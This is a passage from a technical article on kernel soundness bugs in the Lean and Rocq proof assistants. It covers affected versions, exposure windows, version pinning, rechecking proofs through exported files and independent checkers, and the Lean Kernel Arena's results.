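| Wrong information about aliases for names | "a long time ago" | A plugin or a crafted compiled file | Yes |
| Too few checks on built-in types | 8.10 | A crafted compiled file | Only coqchk has it |
| Audit misses an unsafe setting after inlining | 8.6 | Modules and a disabled safety check | No, it rejects the file |
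| Audit misses an unsafe setting when one module is applied to another | 8.11 or earlier | Modules and a disabled safety check | No, it rejects the file |

The list doesn't explain why these bugs remain open, but its entries suggest some reasons. Four of the bugs need input that an honest author would rarely write, and for the other two a careful user can run coqchk. The buffer overflow also involves OCaml, the language Rocq is written in, so Rocq's developers may not be able to fix it alone. These are fair reasons to put other work first, although they depend on authors being honest, as do many of the list's risk ratings.

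The inlining bug shows how an audit can miss an unsafe step. Rocq has functors, which are modules that take other modules as input. If a functor's input has a parameter marked for inlining, Rocq copies the parameter's definition into the result but drops the record that universe checking was off for that definition. Universe checking keeps types in a hierarchy of levels, and without it one can prove `False`. `Print Assumptions` then reports the proof of `False` as free of assumptions.

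Jason Gross, who found this gap, improved the same command in Rocq 9.2.0 by making it inspect the types of axioms. VulnCheck lists versions up to and including 9.2.0 as affected, so that change didn't close the gap.

CVE-2026-72714 involves the same safety check. A user can turn universe checking off inside a module with `Unset Universe Checking`, and Rocq should turn it back on when the module ends. But Rocq keeps two copies of the setting and restores only one, so the command that displays the setting shows the check as on while the kernel still accepts terms that violate it. A user can then prove `False` with Hurkens' paradox, a known contradiction in type systems without a proper universe hierarchy.

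It is unclear whether this bug is still open. OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* (2026), last changed on 27 August, states that no fix is available and links to a public proof of concept. Fedora closed its ticket, Vasilev's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026), on 6 October when it shipped Rocq 9.3.0, which might suggest a repair. But the ticket's description still lists no available fix, the update that closed it covered 209 packages, and a release candidate of Rocq 9.3 was already out in July, a month before the CVE entry.

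Until Rocq's developers confirm a repair, users should assume that 9.3.0 has the bug too. They can search the source code of everything they import for `Unset Universe Checking`, which has few legitimate uses in a finished proof. They can't search a compiled file from a stranger this way, so they should rebuild it from source or refuse it.

### Falso

In 2015 Guillaume Claret published a proof of `False` as an installable Coq package, which was more conspicuous than an entry in a list of known bugs. He named it after Falso, a spoof proof system. After one import, a user could prove any statement in a single step. Claret's *A proof of false in Coq* showed that an axiom audit of such a theorem found no axioms.

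The package exploited a bug that Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot had discovered in `vm_compute`, one of Coq's fast evaluators. In a data type with more than 256 constructors, the evaluator could confuse one constructor with another. The bug was in every release since 8.1, but it didn't affect coqchk because coqchk doesn't use that evaluator.

When Claret published the package, the latest stable version, 8.4pl5, was still affected. The developers repaired the main branch in late March 2015, then copied the repair to 8.4, 8.3 and 8.2 on 1 April and to 8.1 in November. Falso probably didn't speed this up much, since Dénès and Pédrot worked on Coq themselves. But it showed people who would never read a bug tracker that a proof could pass the audit and still be worthless.

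The package was soon removed from opam, the repository from which Coq users install libraries. Claret attributes the removal to "political turmoil" without further explanation. Removing it also made practical sense, because any project could have imported it as an ordinary dependency. Claret still thought somebody should maintain a package with a proof of `False` for each version of Coq with a known bug. The Lean Kernel Arena now has a similar collection for Lean, but as test files for checkers, which nobody can import into a proof by mistake.

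## Pinned versions and how the fix reaches users

A repaired release only helps projects that switch to it. Most Lean and Rocq projects record the versions they build with in a version pin, which stays the same until somebody edits it. Until then, the project keeps using the faulty kernel.

### How projects fix their versions

A Lean project has two pins. The first is a text file named `lean-toolchain` with a single line, such as:

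```
leanprover/lean4:v4.30.0
```

Elan, Lean's version manager, reads this line, downloads that version if necessary and runs it, including its kernel. The line can also name a moving target such as `stable`, but the Lean Language Reference's *Managing Toolchains with Elan* says that projects should typically name a specific version, which makes it easier for developers to coordinate and to build older versions of the project.

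The second pin is the manifest, `lake-manifest.json`, which lists the exact version of every library the project uses, directly or through other libraries. Lean's build tool, Lake, makes the local copies match this list before it builds the project. If the manifest is missing, Lake fetches the latest versions that match the project's settings, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lake* explains, so two people could build the same source against different library versions.

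The two pins usually have to change together, because each version of Mathlib targets a particular version of Lean. In December 2025, Patrick Nicodemus had just set his default Lean version to 4.26.0, but Lean downloaded 4.27.0-rc1 because the command `lake update` fetches a newer Mathlib and changes the toolchain file to match. Compiled files don't carry over between Lean versions, so Lake then has to rebuild everything or download files that someone else built with the new version.

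Users can install Rocq and its libraries through opam, a package manager. A project's opam file lists the versions of Rocq and of each library that the project accepts, often as a range, and a user can request an exact version. Many people instead install the Rocq Platform, formerly the Coq Platform, which combines one version of Rocq with library versions chosen to work together. Its maintainers recommend it to both beginners and experts.

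The Platform is slow to adopt new versions because its maintainers test each library and ask its authors which version to include. Rocq 9.0.0 came out on 12 March 2025, and Rocq Platform (2025) gave a deadline for the matching Platform release of 24 October, more than seven months later, or 21 November if there were difficulties.

Projects need to pin versions because new ones break old proofs. Kevin Buzzard, who is formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, said in June 2025 that Lean promised no backward compatibility. His project updates to the current Lean and Mathlib about once a week. A finished proof that nobody maintains stays on the versions it was pinned to.

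### Measuring the exposure window

The exposure window lasts from the release that introduced a bug until a user runs a repaired version. The developers determine when the repaired version is released, and how soon the user runs it after that depends on the user and on whoever packages the software for them.

According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703 rocq* (2026), the Rocq bug with calls between recursive definitions (CVE-2026-72703) entered in Coq 8.20, and Rocq 9.2.0 fixed it. Rocq's *Releases* dates Coq 8.20.0 to 4 September 2024, and Rocq (2026) dates version 9.2.0 to 27 March 2026, so even a user who installed both versions on the day of release had the bug for 569 days.

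| User | Runs a repaired version from | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Installs Rocq 9.2.0 on the day of release | 27 March 2026 | 569 days |
| Waits for the opam package | 2 April 2026 | 575 days |
| Upgrades when the CVE entry appears | 24 August 2026 | 719 days |
| Waits for Fedora 45's update | 6 October 2026 | 762 days |
| Stays on Coq 8.20.1 | Not yet | 822 days by 5 December 2026 |

The opam date comes from OCaml's *coq-core* (2026). The CVE entry appeared 150 days after the repair, so users who relied on security notices had no reason to hurry before then. Platform users fared worse, because Platform release 2026.07.0, which Sylvain announced on the Rocq forum, contains Rocq 9.1 and therefore still has the bug. The Platform has also offered Coq 8.20.1 as a compatibility version for people moving libraries to a newer release.

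Each bug affects its own range of versions, so a recent upgrade may fix one and leave another. Rocq (2026) lists a soundness fix to the guard checker in version 9.1.1, released on 2 February, but anyone who upgraded to get it still had CVE-2026-72703. Version 9.2.0 still had CVE-2026-72704, according to OSV.

For CVE-2026-72705, the bug that plain definitions could trigger, Fedora's record covers only the last part of the window. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026) opened on 24 August and closed 43 days later, on 6 October, when Rocq 9.3.0 reached stable Fedora 45. Fedora 44 followed the next day. Testing took little of the 43 days, because the packagers submitted the Fedora 45 update on 3 October, 40 days after the record opened.

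Fedora's users were not necessarily exposed for those 43 days. Red Hat's security team opens such tickets on a best-effort basis and leaves the packager to find out whether the flaw affects the packaged version. The ticket doesn't record which version Fedora had before. If it was 9.2.0, users were already safe, but if it was older, they had waited since 27 March, or 193 days.

FreeBSD's Lean package was also behind. FreshPorts' *lean4* (2024), a page that tracks the package, shows that it last changed on 31 July 2026, which left it at Lean 4.32.1. Lean 4.32.2, which included the repair for the false Collatz disproof, had been out for three days by then. FreeBSD's quarterly branch, for users who prefer fewer changes, had 4.31.0, which also lacked the previous repair. FreshPorts had stopped processing new changes, so it is uncertain whether FreeBSD still offered 4.32.1 in mid-August.

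Some users get repairs later because they accept only stable releases. For the string-slicing flaw that Trail of Bits found, this added at least 35 days. The release candidate with the repair was out by 10 August, and the stable version 4.34.0 followed on 14 September. Between those dates, Lean's developers released stable version 4.33.1, which included several kernel repairs but not this one.

### Options for a project that cannot upgrade

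A project may be unable to upgrade to the newest version of its proof checker because a library it needs does not support that version yet, or because too many proofs would break. It can then backport the fix to its old version, move to the nearest point release, or keep building with the old version and check the result with a current kernel.

Backporting a fix, which means copying it to an older version, avoids changes to the proofs. Lean's developers rarely do this. In *Kernel error in Aesop*, Goldstein (2025) asked about backporting, and Kim Morrison replied that they were not yet ready to backport fixes to earlier stable versions unless the bug was a show-stopper. Goldstein's problem was with a tactic, and it went away when he moved from Lean 4.20.0 to a release candidate, but he noted that external dependencies could have made the upgrade tricky.

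A project can patch Lean, build it from source and register the result with Elan. Applying one patch is easy enough, but by the end of August 2026, a project on 4.30.0 could have needed as many as nine, along with a newer GMP library. It is also easy to miss one, such as #14843, the follow-up to #14807. If the project selects the patched version through an Elan override, Elan stores the override in the user's own settings, so a colleague who downloads the project gets the unpatched version named in `lean-toolchain`.

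Installing a point release takes little work if the project is already on the right series. Going from 4.32.0 to 4.32.2, for example, means editing one line and rebuilding. But the notes for 4.32.2 in the Lean Language Reference list only the Collatz repair. The repair for #14613, which also affected Comparator users, came in 4.33.0 along with breaking changes. Lean's developers encouraged everybody on 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade to 4.33.1, which requires accepting those changes.

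The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 208 changes. The one most likely to cause trouble makes tactics stricter about when two types count as equal, so a tactic may stop applying a lemma it used to apply. Users can restore the old behaviour with an option while they repair their proofs. Another change makes the kernel stop at a fixed recursion depth, which can prevent it from checking a deep but valid proof until the author raises the limit. An error after an upgrade is therefore weak evidence that the proof exploited a bug.

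The third option is to keep the source and its pins, build the project with its old Lean, write an export file, and have a current kernel check that file. According to *Export format*, a chapter of ammkrn's guide for writers of external checkers, nobody has to trust the exporter, because the external checker verifies the exported declarations and prints them back for the user to read. The Lean Kernel Arena shows that this works across versions. One of its bogus proofs was exported with Lean 4.29.1, and the official kernel of 4.28.0 accepts the file while the current one rejects it.

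This requires a second run of the checks and enough disk space for the export file. It also requires an exporter that works with the old Lean, because compiled files from one version don't load in another. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists separate versions of the official exporter, *lean4export*, for most Lean releases. The one for Lean 4.32.2 appeared on 11 August, two weeks after that release. Reservoir lists none for 4.32.1 or 4.33.1, so users of those releases would have to build a neighbouring version of the exporter themselves.

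The approach can fail when the export format or the kernel changes. Xue (2025) reported in *docs for kernel type checking rules for Lean.Expr* that nanoda had rejected an export of Lean's own library. Chris Bailey, nanoda's developer, traced the rejection to recent changes in how Lean's kernel handles text strings. A development branch of nanoda with the matching changes accepted all 131,241 declarations.

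Exporting Mathlib failed for a different reason. Some of its declaration names contained spaces, which the export format could not represent at the time, and nanoda crashed on the result. Bailey concluded that no version of the exporter could handle Mathlib properly until the format changed, which it since has. A project pinned to a Lean version from before the change may therefore have to adapt the newer exporter to its old Lean, or use a checker old enough to read the old format, which would bring back that checker's bugs.

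For a finished proof, exporting is usually the best of the three options, because the current kernel can then check the proof without any change to the project. A project still under development should take the point release and plan the larger upgrade, since it will need later fixes too. Backporting makes sense mainly for an organisation that already maintains its own copy of Lean or Rocq.

### Why checkers need version records too

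A claim that a proof was "checked with nanoda" is of little use without the version. One copy of nanoda rejected Xue's valid export because it was too old for Lean's new kernel rules. Another copy, a week old, accepted the false Collatz disproof because it lacked a recent repair.

A checker written in Lean is itself pinned to a Lean version. The version of Carneiro's lean4lean in Lean's package index, dated 10 October 2026, builds on Lean 4.33.0-rc2. That release candidate predates the runtime and GMP repairs in 4.33.1, so a copy of lean4lean built with it probably still has the reference-count overflow and, on Linux, perhaps the old GMP, even though lean4lean's own code is newer than both repairs. Its record should therefore include the Lean version that compiled it.

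### A computation frozen on Lean 4.30.0

A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 25 = 5² and 27 = 3³. Erdős, and later Mollin and Walsh, conjectured that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, proved in Lean that no such triple exists below 10^14. The paper is dated July and came out in September 2026. The proof uses Lean 4.30.0, which predates all of the summer's kernel repairs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.30.0* (2026) dates that version to 26 May.

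In any such triple, the first and last numbers would have to be odd. Only seven pairs of odd powerful numbers below 10^14 differ by two, and in each case the number between them is not powerful. For example, the number between 25 and 27 is 26, which is divisible by 2 only once. To prove that there are no other pairs, Mian and Siddique split the range into intervals. For each interval, the kernel lists the odd powerful numbers and compares the count and the pairs with expected values.

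Each comparison is a separate theorem, called a certificate. The proof up to 10^14 uses 3,204 certificates, and the proof of a second theorem, with a limit of 10^12, uses another 320. Rechecking all 3,524 takes about 46 CPU-hours. The first theorem implies the second, so a reader could skip the 320 and recheck the result in about 30 CPU-hours.

Mian and Siddique then froze the source files. Their saved logs and axiom audits come from builds of exactly those files, so they left two known slips in the comments uncorrected and put all later work in new files. Automatic tests rerun the supporting lemmas after every change, but checking the certificates takes more computing time than is available for free. The freeze keeps the evidence matched to the source but also ties it to Lean 4.30.0, and no saved log records whether a repaired kernel accepts the certificates.

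Most of the summer's kernel bugs require specially constructed declarations, which this kind of proof doesn't need. The old GMP library is a greater concern, because nearly all of the 46 hours are kernel arithmetic. But a separate Python program computed the expected values for every certificate, so a GMP error could go unnoticed only if the wrong result happened to match Python's, which is very unlikely.

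Exporting this proof would avoid porting it to a newer Mathlib, but not the computation. The proof in each certificate amounts to "this program evaluates to true", so any kernel that checks it has to run the program again. Someone outside the project would first have to build the certificates with Lean 4.30.0 to have something to export, which would roughly double the computing time, to about 92 CPU-hours in total. If the authors published an export file, that would fall by half.

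### What to record with a proof

A stranger should be able to repeat the check years later with a kernel that does not exist yet. For that, a published proof needs the following:

- **The source and the exact version of Lean or Rocq**, with the operating system and where the build came from, which can determine its GMP version.
- **The exact version of every library.** In Lean the manifest provides this. For Rocq, authors should list each opam package by version, since a range in the opam file doesn't show which one they used. opam's own records include a checksum of the source archive.
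- **The origin of the theorem's statement.** Mian and Siddique copied their definition of "powerful" from Google DeepMind's public collection of formalised conjectures and noted the exact revision.
- **The output of the axiom audit.**
- **An export file, its checksum and the exporter's version.** The Lean Kernel Arena lists the exporter and Lean versions for its test files.
- **Each checker that accepted the proof**, with its revision, the compiler or Lean version that built it, the options used and the date.
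- **The time and memory the check needs.** Mian and Siddique report a peak of 7.9 GB for a single process and provide a script for a 64 GB machine, so a reader knows in advance that a laptop may not be enough.

Results of later rechecks should go in a separate dated file, so that adding them doesn't alter the sources that the original logs describe. If storage is limited, authors should drop the compiled files before the export file. Compiled files are useful only with the Lean version that made them, whereas someone can write a new checker for an export file if a description of its format survives.

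## Rechecking a large library with repaired checkers

Repairing a kernel does not verify the theorems that only the faulty version has checked. Mathlib has about 285,000 theorems, and people who rely on them want to know whether any were accepted only because of the bug. To find out, they can recheck all of Mathlib with Lean's official kernel in about 34 minutes of computing time.

Moving Mathlib to a repaired version of Lean already rechecks much of the library, because Lean has to rebuild every file and the new kernel checks each declaration it receives. A separate recheck also catches declarations that a metaprogram stored without sending them to the kernel, and it can use other checkers, which may not share the official kernel's remaining bugs.

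### The procedure for Mathlib

With the exporter and nanoda installed, the commands look roughly like this:

```
git checkout <commit>
lake exe cache get                      # or: lake build
lake env leanchecker --fresh Mathlib
lake env lean4export Mathlib > mathlib.export
nanoda_bin config.json
```

The first line selects a known version of Mathlib, and the second downloads compiled files to avoid a long build. The later steps recheck the downloaded proofs but can't confirm that they came from the source code, so anyone who distrusts the download can replace the second line with `lake build`.

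The third line replays the library with leanchecker, called lean4checker in older sources. It reads the compiled files, sorts the declarations so that each comes after the ones it uses, and passes them to Lean's kernel one at a time. With `--fresh` it also rechecks the imported files instead of assuming they are correct. lean4lean works the same way but has its own kernel. In 2024 Carneiro measured how long each took to check the then-current Mathlib on a single thread of a laptop processor: 44.5 minutes for lean4checker and 58.8 minutes for lean4lean.

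This step is easy to run with the wrong kernel, because leanchecker calls the kernel of the Lean version the project is pinned to. On a Mathlib commit from June 2026, it would use the faulty kernel again and accept whatever that kernel accepted before. A current kernel can read the export file, so checking that file is the useful check for old commits.

The last two lines write the export file and run nanoda on it. Other checkers can read the same file, including the current official kernel. The person running the recheck then has to interpret any disagreement:

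| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All checkers accept | No proof in the library depends on the repaired bug | Publish the result |
| The old official kernel accepts, the repaired one rejects | A proof used the bug, or the repair is too strict, or the proof exceeds a new limit | Find the first rejected declaration and examine it |
| One external checker rejects | That checker is out of date or lacks a feature | Update it and run it again |
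| Several unrelated checkers reject the same declaration | The official kernel has another soundness bug | Reduce the proof and report it |
| A checker crashes, runs out of time or declines | No result | Give it more memory or time, or use another |

The second and fourth rows are the serious ones, but the third is more common, as Xue found with an outdated nanoda.

Whoever runs the recheck should publish the list of permitted axioms and the complete logs, including those from runs that failed or timed out, along with the version details that any published proof needs. The logs should also give the number of declarations checked, which nanoda prints when it finishes. A reader can compare this number with another checker's to see whether one of them skipped part of the library.

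### What Mathlib checks routinely

In *What are all the checks in Mathlib* (May 2025), Rute asked which faults the library's automatic tests would catch. Yury Kudryashov replied that the tests did not check for extra axioms. Mathlib relied on Lean's warning about unfinished proofs and on human reviewers to reject any contribution that declared an axiom. If Lean silently dropped a theorem, nobody would notice until somebody tried to use it. Kudryashov thought this arrangement worked well as long as nobody was deliberately trying to fool the maintainers.

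Mathlib already used leanchecker by then. Contributors had suggested in 2024 that it run periodically instead of on every change, because the maintainers could deal with a failure afterwards. One of them pointed out that this assumes no contributor is malicious.

By January 2026 Mathlib also had a daily nanoda check. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?*, noticed that its configuration permits `Lean.trustCompiler`, an axiom associated with compiled evaluation, in addition to the three standard axioms. Chris Bailey, nanoda's developer, explained that every export contains this axiom because two definitions in Lean's core library mention it. Permitting it does no harm because nanoda cannot run compiled code, and without that ability the axiom only asserts that `True` is true. According to Hanson, the check would still catch a proof by compiled evaluation.

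The daily check therefore closes most of the gap that Kudryashov described for axioms. A bad theorem could still stay in the library for up to a day before the check runs. That delay is a small risk for a library whose reviewers have read the theorem's source code, but it would be too long for somebody about to pay out a prize.

Mathlib's maintainers do not appear to have published a separate report on a recheck after the July and August 2026 repairs. The closest equivalent is the Lean Kernel Arena's Mathlib test. The Arena exported the library with Lean 4.36.0, and the official kernel of Lean 4.35.0, nanoda, lean4lean and 22 other checkers accepted it. Both Lean versions are later than the August repairs, so the current Mathlib does not depend on the bugs that those repairs fixed. The result doesn't cover theorems deleted or reproved between June and November. Clearing an older version that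 a finished project still uses requires exporting and checking that version.

### The Kernel Arena's results in November 2026

Breitner (2026) opened the discussion of the *Lean Kernel Arena* in January 2026, and by late February the Arena had five checkers. The November round lists 36, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX. The Arena runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and some corner cases where either answer is acceptable. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by speed.

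| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Time for Mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 | 150 | 63 seconds | 5.0 GB |
| rpylean | Python | 93, accepted 4 | 148, declined 2 | 96 seconds | 4.4 GB |
| kefir | Rust | 97 | 150 | 5.7 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148, declined 2 | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| con-leche | Lean | 94, declined 3 | 144, declined 6 | 17.0 minutes | 4.9 GB |
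| Official kernel, 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143, rejected 7 | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |

A checker may decline a test that needs a feature it lacks, and the Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declining. A checker can therefore have no wrong answers because it declined many tests. For example, evmlean, which is written in Solidity, a language for Ethereum blockchain programs, gave no wrong answers but declined 44 of the valid tests, including Mathlib.

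Mathlib is by far the largest of the valid tests. Its export is 5.9 GB because the format records every expression piece by piece. In the discussion of Breitner's project, a participant exported a one-line theorem about adding natural numbers, and the result was 572 lines long, including the definitions the theorem depends on.

The times in the table are "virtual CPU time", not readings from a clock. The Arena counts the instructions that the processor carries out and divides by a fixed rate of 6 billion per second. For the official kernel, 33.7 minutes corresponds to about 12.1 trillion instructions:

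```
33.7 min × 60 s/min × 6 billion instructions/s ≈ 12.1 trillion instructions
```

Counting instructions makes results from different machines comparable, since a busy or slow computer does not inflate the count. The actual running time can be longer or shorter than the virtual time. On a processor that averages 2 billion instructions per second on this task, the official kernel would take about 101 minutes. A checker that splits the work among several processor cores may finish in much less than its virtual time.

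Bailey attributed nanoda's speed to the fact that it does only one job and so can use simpler data structures than the official kernel. That doesn't explain why nano-lean is 32 times as fast as the official kernel. Speed alone is no reason to choose a checker for this task. Fast checkers tend to save earlier results and reuse them, and a cache of this kind caused #14806 in the official kernel. rpylean is nearly as fast as nano-lean but accepts four invalid proofs.

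Of the 36 checkers, 25 accepted Mathlib, nine crashed, timed out or declined, and two rejected it. One of the two, canonical-min, also rejects the Arena's first tutorial test, a single basic definition. The other, metalean-fast, accepts five invalid proofs, including the test based on the false Collatz disproof. Given these errors, neither rejection is a reason to doubt Mathlib. lean4lean accepts Mathlib but rejects seven other valid tests, so it could easily raise a false alarm on a different project.

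### How much a second checker adds

Suppose each of two checkers would wrongly accept 1 in 100 bad proofs. Nobody knows the true rate, but an assumed one is enough to show how much the chance of both accepting the same bad proof depends on whether they fail independently.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that a bad proof passes both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
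| One fifth of each checker's misses come from shared code | 0.002 + 0.008 × 0.008 | About 1 in 480 |
| Same code throughout | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Independent faults, but an attacker tries 10,000 different bad proofs | 1 − 0.9999^10,000 | About 63% that at least one passes |

In the second row, a small amount of shared code raises the pair's risk by a factor of about 20. Faults in the shared code account for nearly all of the remaining risk, and adding a third checker with the same code would not reduce the risk from those faults.

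The last row describes an attacker who can run both checkers before submitting and submit only a proof that passes. The row still assumes that the attacker tries bad proofs at random. An attacker who already knows a bug in each checker may be able to combine the bugs, as Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did. The 1 in 10,000 figure from the first row does not apply to such an attacker.

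The Arena's results show that real checkers do not fail independently. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof. Together they make 29 such mistakes, but on only 14 of the 97 tests. Six of the nine accept the same file, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. Some of those six are variants of one another, but they still come from four different families.

Two of the nine checkers, nanoclo and lazylean, are written in different languages (Rust and C++). nanoclo accepts two invalid proofs and lazylean accepts three. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of invalid proofs that both accept would be 97 × (2/97) × (3/97), or about 0.06. Both actually accept two, more than 30 times as many. The factor of 30 is only a rough indication, because people add tests where checkers have failed before, so the tests aren't a random sample of bad proofs.

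Checkers can share a mistake without sharing any code. Breitner noted that people who write checkers have little specification to work from other than the official kernel. If the kernel's code leaves out a condition, someone who learns the rules from it may leave out the same condition. nanoda's developer wrote it separately from the official kernel, but it still accepted the bogus proof for #14807.

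The 25 acceptances of Mathlib are therefore much weaker evidence than 25 independent checks would be. Grouping the checkers by name leaves 17 families. For instance, kefir and kefir-wasm come from the same revision of the same program, and the four checkers whose names begin with "con-" all decline the same six valid tests. Checkers with different names may also be related. Adding one checker with a different design is better than adding several variants of the same one. One candidate is kiota, which the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes as written from scratch. It works out how each data type's induction principle computes, whereas a checker could copy this information from the export file. It accepted Mathlib in 36.8 minutes and accepts none of the invalid tests, although it declines two of them.

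Mathlib is closer to the independent case than to the attacker's, because reviewers read each contribution and contributors were trying to prove real theorems. If the repaired kernel and a current nanoda both accept the library, it is very unlikely to contain a bad proof. Acceptance by both is weaker evidence for an untrusted proof, because its author may have run both checkers on it in advance.

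### Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath

Rocq's separate checker, rocqchk, rechecks the contents of compiled `.vo` files and can list the axioms they rely on. Compiled files from one version of Rocq do not load in another, so a maintainer has to rebuild the library from source with the repaired version before running rocqchk. A Lean user, by contrast, can export an old library without changing its source.

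rocqchk shares a lot of code with Rocq's kernel, so the second row of the table above fits it better than the first. It is most useful against faults in the parts that it doesn't share, above all fast evaluators like the one behind Claret's Falso package. Since it does not use them, a proof that relies on a long fast evaluation can take far longer in rocqchk than in Rocq.

A checker that shares less code with Rocq would provide a better second check. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, includes one, but when Carneiro compared it with lean4lean in 2024, it could not yet check Coq's standard library because it lacked template polymorphism and one of Coq's rules for comparing functions.

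Since Isabelle does not normally store its proofs, rechecking the Archive of Formal Proofs means rerunning every proof script with a repaired version of Isabelle. This repeats both the tactics' search and the kernel's inferences, and a script may fail for reasons unrelated to soundness. It also uses only one kernel. Carneiro cites a 2021 proof checker for Isabelle's logic by Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf, but using such a checker requires Isabelle to record the proofs.

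Metamath, an older system with a very small set of rules, is the easiest of these to recheck. Its libraries are text files that contain every step of every proof, and a verifier does little more than substitute expressions for variables and compare the results. Because this is so simple, many people have written verifiers in different programming languages, and the maintainers of set.mm, Metamath's main library, run several of them on proposed changes. After a verifier is repaired, a user can run it on the same text file without rebuilding or exporting anything. However, Metamath introduces definitions as axioms, so a basic verifier cannot detect a contradictory definition, and the maintainers need separate checks for those.

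### What a clean recheck leaves open

No recheck can rule out an undiscovered bug that every checker used shares. A theorem's statement may also be wrong, and leanchecker cannot test theorems that Lean dropped, because they never reach the compiled files.

A recheck also leaves a gap when proofs use compiled evaluation, because it accepts the resulting axioms again without running the compiled program. Mathlib does not accept such proofs, so a recheck of Mathlib repeats every step, but other projects allow them.

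Tomar (2026), in *The Rank of 3×3 Matrix Multiplication over F_2 Is 23*, describes such a proof in detail. The theorem is about multiplying two 3×3 matrices whose entries are 0 or 1, with arithmetic modulo 2. A method with 23 multiplications has been known since 1976, and Tomar proved that no method of the same general kind can use only 22. A computer search ruled out the possible cases and produced certificates, which programs written in Lean then checked. The kernel confirmed that these programs are correct, meaning that whenever one returns "true", the claim it checked holds.

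Most of the certificates required too much computation for the kernel, so the checking programs ran as compiled code instead, which was between a hundred and a thousand times faster. Each run added an axiom stating that the program had returned "true". The axiom audit of the final theorem lists 4,381,047 of these axioms along with Lean's three standard ones. A kernel replay would recheck the proofs that the programs are correct and that the pieces cover every case, but it would not recheck any of the compiled runs.

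Tomar selected 744 batches of certificates by a hash of their names and rechecked 382 of them with Lean's interpreter, which is 45 to 200 times slower than the compiled code. These were mostly the smaller batches, and all 382 gave the same results as before. This is good evidence against a fault that affects many batches, but poor evidence against a single wrong "true", because well over 99% of the batches had no second run. The interpreter also runs code that Lean's compiler produced, so a compiler bug could affect both runs in the same way.

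A further risk is that Lean looks for the compiled checking program by name and does not verify that the compiled library matches the current definition. If a library is left over from an earlier build, Lean may run an outdated program and record its answer as an axiom. Tomar tried this with a toy example and obtained a proof of `False` that Lean accepted. For the real computation, each batch therefore records a hash of the library it used, and a script rejects any batch whose hash does not match the final build.

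Tomar discarded nearly all of the roughly 13 terabytes of certificates after checking them. Repeating every compiled run would require regenerating them, and the original computation took about 478,000 hours of processor time. That computation used Lean 4.30.0, which predates the summer's kernel repairs.

Tomar later produced a second proof that avoids the gap by having the kernel evaluate every check. The proof's axiom audit lists only the three standard axioms. The final theorem depends on 14.2 million Lean modules, which took about 530,000 virtual processor-hours to build. The private parts of those modules, which contain the certificates, were again too large to keep. In a random sample of 9,165 private parts from one portion of the proof, 5,912 passed a replay. The other 3,253 could not run because they import parts that no longer exist. Tomar also regenerated 24 randomly chosen packages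 of modules from the rest of the proof, and none failed. A systematic error is therefore unlikely, but rechecking the whole proof with a repaired kernel would require regenerating the missing parts first, which would take roughly as much computation as the original build.

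## Searching archived proofs for use of a fixed bug

The clean result for the current Mathlib does not cover its older versions or the thousands of other Lean projects. To find out whether anyone used a bug before it was fixed, an auditor has to list the proofs that a faulty version of the checker accepted, recheck them with a repaired version, sort the rejections by cause, and trace everything that depends on a bad proof.

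### Listing and rechecking the proofs

A proof belongs on the list if a faulty version checked it, whatever the date. A project that still pins Lean 4.30.0 is as exposed to the Collatz bug today as it was before the repair. The git history of a Lean project records every change of version:

```
git log --date=short --format='%h %ad' -- lean-toolchain
```

The auditor can check the last commit before each change, plus any revision that a paper cites. Checking only the newest revision would miss a bogus lemma that somebody used for a published result and then deleted.

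For some bugs, such as CVE-2026-72703 in Rocq, the range of affected versions is clear. The first release with the Collatz bug is unknown, so the list for that bug has to include every Lean 4 project on a version up to 4.32.1 or on 4.33.0-rc1. The bug needs a nested data type. Searching the export file for one is a safer way to rule out projects than searching the source, because a metaprogram can build such a type without anything in the source that looks like it.

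Rebuilding an old project usually takes longer than rechecking it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 175,187 files. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) reports that building them took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda checked the exported proof in under 28 minutes. Auditing many projects would take much less time if authors published their export files.

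The auditor should run two controls. The first is to run the old kernel on the same export file. If it also rejects the file, the repair did not cause the rejection. The second is to run the repaired kernel on a known exploit, such as the Lean Kernel Arena's test for the Collatz bug, to confirm that this copy contains the repair.

### Sorting the rejections

Most failures in an old project have harmless causes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of the 26 Lean files behind one website's claims of machine-checked results. Six kernels accepted all 26. But two files no longer compiled under the newest Lean, and the axiom lists of eight theorems in the others now included `Classical.choice`, which the website's pages did not mention.

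The website reproduces the second effect with a one-line theorem about even numbers, whose proof needs a standard fact about comparing natural numbers. Up to version 4.35.0, Lean found a lemma for this that doesn't depend on the axiom `Classical.choice`. Version 4.36.0 no longer had that lemma, so Lean used another that does, and the theorem came to depend on the axiom although nobody had changed the file. An auditor who only rebuilt everything with the newest Lean and compared the axiom audits would have got ten alarms, none of them caused by misuse. The most common real fault, which no kernel could detect, was that statements on the website were stronger than what the files proved. This happened thirteen times.

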